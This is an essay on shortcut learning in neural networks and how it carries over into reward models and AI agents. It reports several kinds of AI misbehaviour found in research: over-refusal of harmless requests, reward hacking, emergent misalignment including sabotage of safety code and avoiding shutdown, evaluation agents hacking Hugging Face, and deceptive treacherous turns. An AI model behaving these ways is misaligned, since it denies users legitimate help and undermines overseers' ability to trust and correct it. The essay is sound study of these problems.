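Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. They believe that the training objectives for their tasks were close to what the designers intended. They worry that bias from a badly specified objective would come to dominate, because greater capability would reduce the other sources of error but not this one. The health-risk score has this kind of fault because it predicted cost instead of need. On this reasoning, the score is a better precedent for advanced AI than the pneumonia detector, even though the detector is the one Shah and colleagues describe as having a misgeneralized goal.

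## Whether better data and larger models remove shortcuts

Sceptics who regard shortcuts as ordinary errors expect broader datasets and larger networks to remove most of them. Whether they are right depends partly on why training produces shortcuts, because extra data addresses some causes but not others.

### Why training settles on a shortcut

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of shortcuts. In the first, the misleading cue improves the score on the training data, so the best-scoring network has to use it. Its example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph didn't show. The coloured digits had the same problem, because colour matched the training labels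 more often than shape did.

The other cause is underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. If $\mathcal R_{\mathcal P}(f)$ is the average loss of a network $f$ on data from the training source $\mathcal P$, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of networks that training could produce, these near-equals are

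$$\mathcal F^*=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathcal R_{\mathcal P}(f)\approx\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\mathcal R_{\mathcal P}(f')\Big\}$$

Some members of $\mathcal F^*$ may use the intended rule and others a shortcut. Engineers can't distinguish them with an ordinary test, so arbitrary details of training can determine which one they get.

To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in such details, for example the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal what rule a network has learned. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, networks with equivalent scores on held-out data behaved differently on the stress tests. If a conflict in the data were the whole explanation, these networks should have failed in the same way.

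This partly supports the sceptics. In an underspecified problem, a network loses no accuracy on ordinary tests by learning the intended rule, so engineers don't have to sacrifice test scores to get a network that also works on other kinds of data. But more data from the same source won't necessarily make the network more likely to learn that rule.

The amount of data matters most when it includes exceptions to the shortcut. In the cow example, a large network might memorise the 50 unusual photographs. A million photographs from the same source would include 50,000 exceptions, and learning to recognise the animals might then be easier than memorising so many. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, classifying by animal and classifying by background would fit even a million photographs equally well.

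In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) created exact ties of this kind. They trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them predicted the label. They then showed the networks pictures in which the cues disagreed, such as one that combined the shape for label 1 with the colour for label 3.

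Networks of all three designs relied heavily on colour, and their answers matched it close to 100% of the time. For two of the designs, answers matched each of the other cues about 33% of the time, as expected from a network that ignored those cues when choosing among three labels. The third design, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, networks tended to use ethnicity first, then gender, then age. None of the three fully explained the networks' answers, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

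Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to how simple each cue is to describe. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple rule. In their experiments, the order of preference hardly changed across ten random initializations, whereas D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random seed could learn different shortcuts. The two results are compatible if chance matters mainly when several cues are about equally simple.

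Engineers can therefore partly predict which shortcuts to look for. But when Scimeca and colleagues removed the cue the networks relied on most, the networks switched to another. Without colour, they used size rather than shape, and without ethnicity, they used gender.

### Remedies that rely on exceptions

Most remedies give more weight to the cases in which a shortcut fails. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed one such method for deep networks in 2019, called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization). Engineers divide the training examples into groups, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Instead of minimizing the average loss over all the examples, training minimizes the average loss in whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

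$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of examples in the group. In the cow example, the network that relied on the background had an average loss of only 0.20, but its loss on the exceptions was 3.0. Group DRO would score it at 3.0, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds were over water and most of the landbirds over land. Group DRO did much better than ordinary training on the rare combinations, but only when the researchers also kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. A network that has memorised every training example has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group for the method to improve. Larger networks memorise more easily, so scale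 can make this remedy less effective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's training method for alignment applies a similar idea to requirements instead of groups.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) offers a less demanding remedy. The early layers of a network compute features of the input, and the last layer weighs those features to produce an answer. If ordinary training already produces good enough features for the intended rule, and the fault is in how the last layer weighs them, engineers can retrain only that layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. For the cows and camels, 25 photographs of each combination might be a start.

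Last-layer retraining assumes that a network that uses grass to identify cows has also learned to recognise the cows themselves. If so, the shortcut is a fairly superficial fault. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group, but that the retrained network remained susceptible to misleading cues. Retraining on a balanced dataset changes which features the last layer uses, but those features may still mix signs of the disease with the cue.

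Labelling every example's group takes a lot of work, and other methods try to avoid it. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a network, notes which training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. With the cows, the first network's mistakes would mostly be the photographs with unusual backgrounds, so the method could find them without background labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes another method with the same aim. Such methods can't help when the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, and *Just Train Twice* still used a small set with group labels to choose its settings.

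In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared specialised methods for coping with new conditions against equally carefully tuned ordinary training, and found that the specialised methods did not reliably do better. They also argued that such a method is incomplete unless it includes a way of choosing its settings without access to the new conditions. Their tests mostly involved changes such as photographs versus drawings, and the methods were not told which cue was misleading. Group DRO is given that information on Waterbirds, which probably explains much of its advantage there.

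Collecting broader data reduces shortcut learning when the extra data breaks the link between the cue and the label. The hospital cue stopped helping the pneumonia detector when both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, and the coin agent ignored the coin less often when its position varied in training. But more data can't make up for a lack of this variation. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) says that when the collected data shares a bias such as similar backgrounds, shortcut learning "will not be mitigated effectively".

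Real data can also contain several misleading cues at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues used pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance on the other. A repair can therefore look successful if researchers check only the cue it was meant to remove.

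### What larger models changed

A larger network doesn't make a problem less underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification in very large networks as a direct consequence of having more adjustable parameters than data points, and more parameters generally allow more rules that fit the data. A larger network helps only if it changes which of those rules training tends to produce.

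Some evidence from image recognition suggests that better data and larger models do remove shortcuts. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied heavily on surface texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Researchers test this with images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) reports that its largest model classified these images by shape far more often than earlier networks did, which brought it much closer to human behaviour.

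Sceptics can fairly cite this as a shortcut that shrank without a targeted fix. However, the large model also learned from far more images than the ImageNet networks, so its size may not be the cause. The test also covers only one preference, so a model that recognises a cow by its shape here could still be influenced by the grass when the cow is small or partly hidden.

### Refusals that depend on wording and format

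Language models train on far broader data than image classifiers, so they are a stronger test of whether broader data removes shortcuts. Developers train them in at least two stages, first to predict large amounts of text and then by fine-tuning on much narrower data, for example to make them refuse harmful requests. Liu, Sun and colleagues found in *DeShortcut-Align* (September 2026) that fine-tuning can introduce shortcuts of its own.

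One study tested openly available reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Before safety training, a model with 7 billion parameters resisted 46% of the harmful requests and refused about 2% of the harmless ones. After reinforcement learning for safety, it resisted almost all of the harmful requests but also refused 74% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests came from collections designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rate in everyday use would be lower.

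To find out whether particular words were responsible, the researchers took 150 harmful requests and used another language model to help write a harmless partner for each. The partner had an innocent purpose, such as defending a computer system, but kept the words that had most affected the refusal. The safety-trained model resisted 98.67% of the harmful requests and refused 94.67% of the harmless partners. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the model could recognise harmful intent, much as the pneumonia detector seemed to recognise pneumonia.

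The models also relied on the standard markers that chat systems put around a user's message to separate it from the model's reply. When the researchers removed these markers but kept the words of the request the same, the models resisted fewer harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on written examples of refusals resisted 99% of one set of harmful requests with the markers and 78% without them.

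Liu and colleagues used a separate remedy for each shortcut. For wording, they hid each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of a refusal. They then trained the model on harmless requests that contained the most influential words. For format, they trained the model to give the same safe answer when the format markers were hidden. When they tested the remedies separately on the 7-billion-parameter model, one remedy clearly made another shortcut worse.

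| Reinforcement learning for safety | Harmless requests refused | Fall in resistance to harmful requests without the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.33% | 6.54 points |
| With the wording remedy only | 28.67% | 12.94 points |
| With the format remedy only | 70.00% | 2.64 points |
| With both | 31.00% | 3.63 points |

The wording remedy alone roughly doubled the model's dependence on format. When the researchers trained a smaller model three times from written examples, the corresponding fall ranged from 21.1 to 25.3 points. That spread is 4.2 points, so an increase of 6.4 is probably more than chance, although those runs are an imperfect guide because the training was of a different kind. The two remedies together reduced both shortcuts. The model refused 32.67% of the harmless partners instead of 94.67%, and its resistance to the harmful requests hardly changed.

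This is a large improvement, but the model still refused about one in three harmless requests, so the sensitive words probably still influence it. Liu and colleagues also tested the repaired models against three methods of tricking a model into harmful answers, and took the good results as confirmation that the models had not switched to other shortcuts. That conclusion is too strong, because those tests used only harmful requests, and a model could pass them by refusing for some other superficial reason. They acknowledge as a limitation that models may exploit other cues, such as where words appear in a request.

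Doubling the model's size did not have a consistent effect. With standard reinforcement learning, a model with 14 billion parameters refused 42% of the harmless requests, compared with 74% for the smaller model. But without the markers, its resistance to harmful requests fell by 11.65 points, compared with 6.54 for the smaller model. When trained on written refusals instead, the larger model depended less on the markers than the smaller one did. Both models are small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in much larger ones.

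These shortcuts are better evidence than the coloured digits, because standard training methods produced them without anyone planting a cue. They also weaken the claim that broad data is enough, since pretraining on a huge range of text did not prevent a narrow second stage of training from teaching a crude rule. But they are no closer to being goals than the classifiers' shortcuts, and the two remedies together weakened both shortcuts.

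### Training a model to agree with itself

Collecting examples that expose a shortcut takes work, so a remedy that needed no new labels would be valuable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (June 2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested a family of training methods that rely mostly on the model's own answers. These methods, called consistency training, reward a model for giving similar answers to related inputs or on repeated attempts. For example, a model might write several answers, choose the one it is most confident in, and train on it.

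In one of their experiments, models scored restaurant reviews for sentiment. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and negative reviews that did not. Models fine-tuned on this selection learned to treat a mention of ambiance as a sign of a positive review. The researchers then applied consistency training and tested the models on 4,279 reviews in which the pattern was reversed.

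Consistency training had no systematic effect on the shortcut, which weakened in 50% of 173 runs, as expected by chance. The same methods usually reduced reward hacking, but in about three quarters of runs they increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. A plausible reason for the null result is that a model's own scores contain little information about whether ambiance is a valid cue. If a model reliably gives a bad review a high score because the review praises the decor, making the model more consistent won't correct the score.

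Two of the methods did use some knowledge of the problem, because they compared prompts with and without a cue known to trigger the unwanted behaviour. One weakened the ambiance shortcut in 14 of 20 runs and the other in only 6 of 20, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from chance. Knowing the cue may therefore be necessary for many remedies but not sufficient.

Africa and Mani planted the shortcut and excluded runs in which the model didn't learn it, so their experiment can't show how often such shortcuts arise. But it shows that models with 7 billion parameters or more, already trained on a wide range of text, can still learn a crude cue from about two thousand reviews. With two models of 70 billion parameters, consistency training weakened the shortcut more often, but it made reward hacking worse in all ten runs. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory because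 they ran each combination only once.

### What someone has to know

The remedies differ in how much they demand of the people who apply them.

| Remedy | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example, such as "cow on sand" |
| Retraining the last layer | A small dataset in which all the groups are equally common |
| Training twice | Exceptions in the training data, and a few examples with group labels |
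| Liu and colleagues' wording remedy | The kind of cue to look for, and harmless requests that contain it |
| Training on self-selected answers | No knowledge of the cue, but the ambiance shortcut persisted |

Most of the remedies that worked required either someone who knew the shortcut or data that exposed it. Sceptics therefore have good evidence that engineers can weaken a known shortcut, often by a large amount. There is much less evidence that better training removes shortcuts nobody has identified, and the main example is the improvement in shape recognition.

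Liu and colleagues' search for influential words shows that people can look for a shortcut without knowing exactly what it is. They didn't need a list of the words in advance. They only had to suspect that words mattered and be able to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. This approach would be harder on a task where people couldn't judge which answers were right, because they couldn't label the examples that expose the shortcut.

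Engineers can also look for unknown shortcuts by training several copies of a network with different seeds and examining the inputs on which the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this would expose some shortcuts, because the seed can change which shortcut a network learns. But it would miss any shortcut that all the copies share. For example, Scimeca and colleagues' networks relied mainly on colour whatever their design or starting point, so copies would mostly agree even on a picture whose shape matched a different label.

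## Whether classifier errors carry over into systems that act

A hidden shortcut in an X-ray model only produces wrong labels, so comparing the model with a misaligned agent is just an analogy. But developers often train chatbots and AI agents using a second model, which has itself learned to judge answers through supervised training. If this second model relies on a shortcut, the chatbot or agent can learn the behaviour that the shortcut rewards. Supervised errors would then be one cause of misbehaviour in systems that act.

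### From comparisons to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices by supervised learning. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $\hat r(x,y)$, and the standard assumption is that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

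$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))}}$$

A reward model is a kind of classifier. Its input is a pair of answers, and its label is the answer a person chose. It is trained with cross-entropy loss, as the classifier for cows and camels was. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted chance that a person chooses it is about 73%.

Developers then train another model, the policy, to write answers that score highly:

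$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for giving answers that differ from those of the original model $\pi_0$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures this difference, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose people often choose the longer of two answers because it contains more information. Length then predicts their choices, and the reward model may learn to score by length. It loses little accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind. But if padding is the easiest way to raise the score, the policy will learn to pad. A cow classifier fails only when someone happens to photograph a cow on a beach, whereas policy training creates its own distribution shift because it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

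### Longer answers and falling quality

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in practice by training 7-billion-parameter models in three settings. WebGPT consists of general questions with human preferences, Stack of technical questions with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD of conversations with automatically generated preferences. Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

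| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer in the data was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT figures show how a small imbalance can grow. Raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores correlated closely with length, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length. Almost none of the policy's gain in reward came from better answers of the same length.

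The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a generous target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the standard reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did one percentage point better than the standard reward model. The judges may also have been biased towards length, and longer answers can be more useful.

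The best evidence that the supervised stage affects what the policy does comes from an experiment on the reward model's training data. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until the remaining data did not favor longer answers. On Stack, this brought the correlation between reward and length down to -0.09. The policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. The same remedy failed on RLCD, where the correlation dropped only to 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the reward model became barely more accurate than guessing.

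Length is only one possible shortcut. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the combined effect of all of a reward model's errors. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized answers against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model gets no further training. It writes $n$ answers, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

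With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, choosing the best of about 150 answers would give the largest gain, 1.0. Choosing the best of 60,000 would give only 0.66, although the chosen answer would look better to the proxy.

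Random noise in the proxy does not easily explain the fall. If each proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, so optimization would still improve the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or some other kind of error was involved. Shortcuts are a natural candidate for that other error, though the experiment did not identify any.

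Some of the results support the sceptics. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors more, but it did not. Both policies are very small by current standards.

Methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, have a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well, and that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization.

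### The same effects in newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much more optimization a reward model can support when it has more data. In their theory, the gain in true quality is at most

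$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy drift further can't raise this limit, and only more data can.

The benefit of more data grows very slowly. The best gain in the experiments closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The theory assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. They might do better by collecting new ones on the policy's own answers, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

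Whether length is still a major problem depends on the reward model and the data. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each and found a correlation of only 0.31 between length and reward. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by comparing their scores for correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same answers expressed with doubt.

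Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to each bias and removing it. This did not significantly reduce the models' overall accuracy. The method did not work well on sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Some of the same researchers then tested how correcting the reward affects the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against one of these reward models and subtracted points for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

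Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think optimization moved from length to another cue that the reward model overrated, because penalizing length discourages hedging. This resembles the image classifiers that switched to a second cue when researchers removed the first. A model forced to be brief may also lose accuracy because it has less room to work out an answer.

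They also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can always show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The optimized policy writes answers that differ from those in the collection, and the moved bias may appear only in those new answers. Testers therefore have to examine the policy's own answers and measure other biases besides the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with all of this evidence.

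### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Wordy or overconfident answers are much milder than the misalignment people fear, but supervised training can also make a language model behave far worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, without reinforcement learning, on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful advice or called for the end of humanity in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

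The rate depended heavily on the questions. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

Betley and colleagues used two main controls, a model trained on secure code and a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither became broadly misaligned. The second control suggests that the misalignment came from the harmful intent the examples implied, not from the code itself. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a later study of openly available models in which training on the educational version still made the models more misaligned than they were originally.

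This resembles underspecification in image classifiers, because the insecure code fits both a narrow rule (write flawed programs) and a broad one (act against the user's interests). Researchers still disagree about why training sometimes produces the broad rule. An important difference from the X-ray cases is that Betley and colleagues deliberately put bad behaviour into the training examples, whereas the hospital cue got into the data by accident.

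Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in open models. They trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two were significantly more misaligned after insecure code on both seeds, and three more were on one seed. The two consistent models had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and the effect generally increased with size. Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

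The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs where broad misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided any significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call the effect an avoidable result of training for too long. But they chose the stopping points by testing for misalignment throughout training, and a developer who didn't suspect the problem would have no reason to run those tests.

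A low rate of bad answers could also reflect a general loss of ability or the choice of judge. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out such explanations with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, from deception to dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the content of the answers caused the increase, not fine-tuning itself. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much chance affects the results.

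### From harmless hacks to agents

Training examples can have this effect without containing anything harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to exploit the scoring of low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. GPT-4.1 then behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by trying to avoid being shut down. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models. This study is closer to the classifier cases than the insecure-code study is, because the models learned to do well on a proxy, although they learned it from demonstrations that researchers had written for the purpose.

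In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model learned to use such exploits during more realistic training and also began to misbehave in other ways. They first gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to cheating. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

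Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Like a classifier's shortcut, this repair worked on inputs similar to the training data but failed on different ones. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating.

Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also works with supervised fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although certain prompts could still bring the unwanted behaviour back.

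Attempts to exploit scoring have also had consequences outside the laboratory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored, rather than following a plan to steal the answers.

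This is a much more serious example of a system concentrating on a proxy than any of the classifier cases. But METR had to infer the agents' motives, and Summerfield and colleagues' warning about attributing goals too readily also applies here. Even knowing the motives wouldn't show which stage of training produced them.

### Whether reinforcement learning does the work

Sceptics can reply that these cases are dangerous because of reinforcement learning and the ability to act. A reward model that overrates long answers does no harm until developers optimize another model against it, and the agents at Hugging Face could do damage because they had tools. On this view, researchers should study agents directly, and failures in supervised classifiers add little evidence.

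Reinforcement learning may make proxy failures and broad misbehaviour more likely or more severe, but both can arise without it. Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under best-of-$n$ sampling, which only selects among answers the model has already generated. Betley, Taylor and Domingues, each with colleagues, produced broad misbehaviour through supervised fine-tuning alone.

These results give less support to using the X-ray cases as evidence about future misalignment. Fine-tuning can make a language model hostile because the model has already learned from its training text how hostile people write. A pneumonia detector has learned nothing similar, so training it on bad labels would make its pneumonia scores wrong but could not make it recommend violence. The fine-tuning studies therefore show that supervised training can have broad effects in a model that already has many abilities,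 but not that a narrow classifier's shortcut is an early form of those effects.

Reward models are a better precedent, because their errors directly affect how another system behaves. Optimization makes the error matter, but the supervised stage helps determine what the error is, as the Stack experiment with balanced data showed. The faults known to have spread this way so far mostly involve style, confidence and flattery. None of the experiments on reward models found a policy that sought power or resisted correction.

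This route also exists only where a learned model does the scoring. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker measures exactly what designers want. Programming tasks usually have weaker checks, since a program can pass every supplied test and still contain a bug. The model in Anthropic's study learned to cheat on these weaker checks. Its misbehaviour was far worse than padding or overconfidence, but it began with flaws in how programming tasks were scored, not with a shortcut in a classifier.

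## Whether eventual detection is reassuring

Researchers, developers and users have found proxy failures in classifiers, reward models and chatbots, and none of these failures led to a catastrophe. An optimist can infer that failures in more advanced systems will also be found before they cause one. If AI improves gradually, its faults should first appear in systems too weak to do great harm, and developers will have time to correct them.

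Classifiers have not caused a catastrophe, but that alone is weak evidence about future AI. A program that scores X-rays could hardly have caused one, whatever future AI turns out to be like, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The case for optimism depends mostly on the claim that small, visible failures will come before large ones.

### Small failures before large ones

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended this claim. He expected AI systems to become more capable, general and independent gradually. By the time any single system could do enormous damage, many weaker ones would already be in use throughout the economy. If AI design had a fundamental safety problem, some of those systems would have failed in less harmful ways, and people would know about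 it.

He did not think a warning guarantees a response. People saw climate change coming and have still not dealt with it adequately, but he thought they were much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

A common objection is the "treacherous turn", in which a system whose goals differ from its designers' hides the difference so that they won't switch it off. Garfinkel replied that deception, too, should appear in weak forms first, with failed attempts and minor successful ones before any with catastrophic consequences. He cited an existing example, a robotic gripper that appeared to be holding an object when it wasn't.

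Lempel asked whether AI systems might not lie at all until they could reliably get away with it. Garfinkel doubted this, pointing out that children lie a lot even though adults often catch them, and that they probably need the practice to get good at it. He thought that even if AI systems got away with 90% of their lies, people would catch some because there would be so many systems. If each lie had an independent 10% chance of being discovered, people would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22 lies. But if whatever hides one lie also hides the others, the chance of catching any of the 22 may be barely higher than the chance of catching a single lie.

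Garfinkel conceded that his argument gets weaker the more suddenly AI advances. A jump in capability would leave fewer intermediate systems to learn from and less time to work on solutions. The resulting system might also differ so much from earlier ones that its problems would have no close precedent.

His argument also depends on people acting on what they notice. He hoped they would not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing in confusing ways. But OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly released models they knew were prone to reward hacking, so a minor failure may not delay a product.

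### When trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is much more pessimistic in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on how the process could fail.

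Trial and error works only if people see a failure, survive it and then fix its cause. Wentworth mentions two well-known ways this could fail. A sudden jump in capability might mean that the first design has to be right, and a deceptive system might behave well until it is too late. But he thinks some simpler problems are more likely.

Training can hide faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the bonus by making the program fail silently, so customers have the same trouble but the executive no longer hears about it. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. It removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook, even in a system with little ability and no intention to deceive.

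His example is also a robot hand, which learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that a human observer would think it had grasped it. Garfinkel treats this kind of trick as a crude deception, which he would expect people to catch before a serious one occurs. Wentworth treats it as evidence that training on human approval produces errors that fool people. Both readings fit the facts, but the trick was easy to expose because anyone could check whether the robot was holding the ball.

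People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's thought experiments, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works as promised, and people build it all over the world, but nobody has asked whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a historical parallel. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could have revealed the long-term harm only by running for decades on a large scale.

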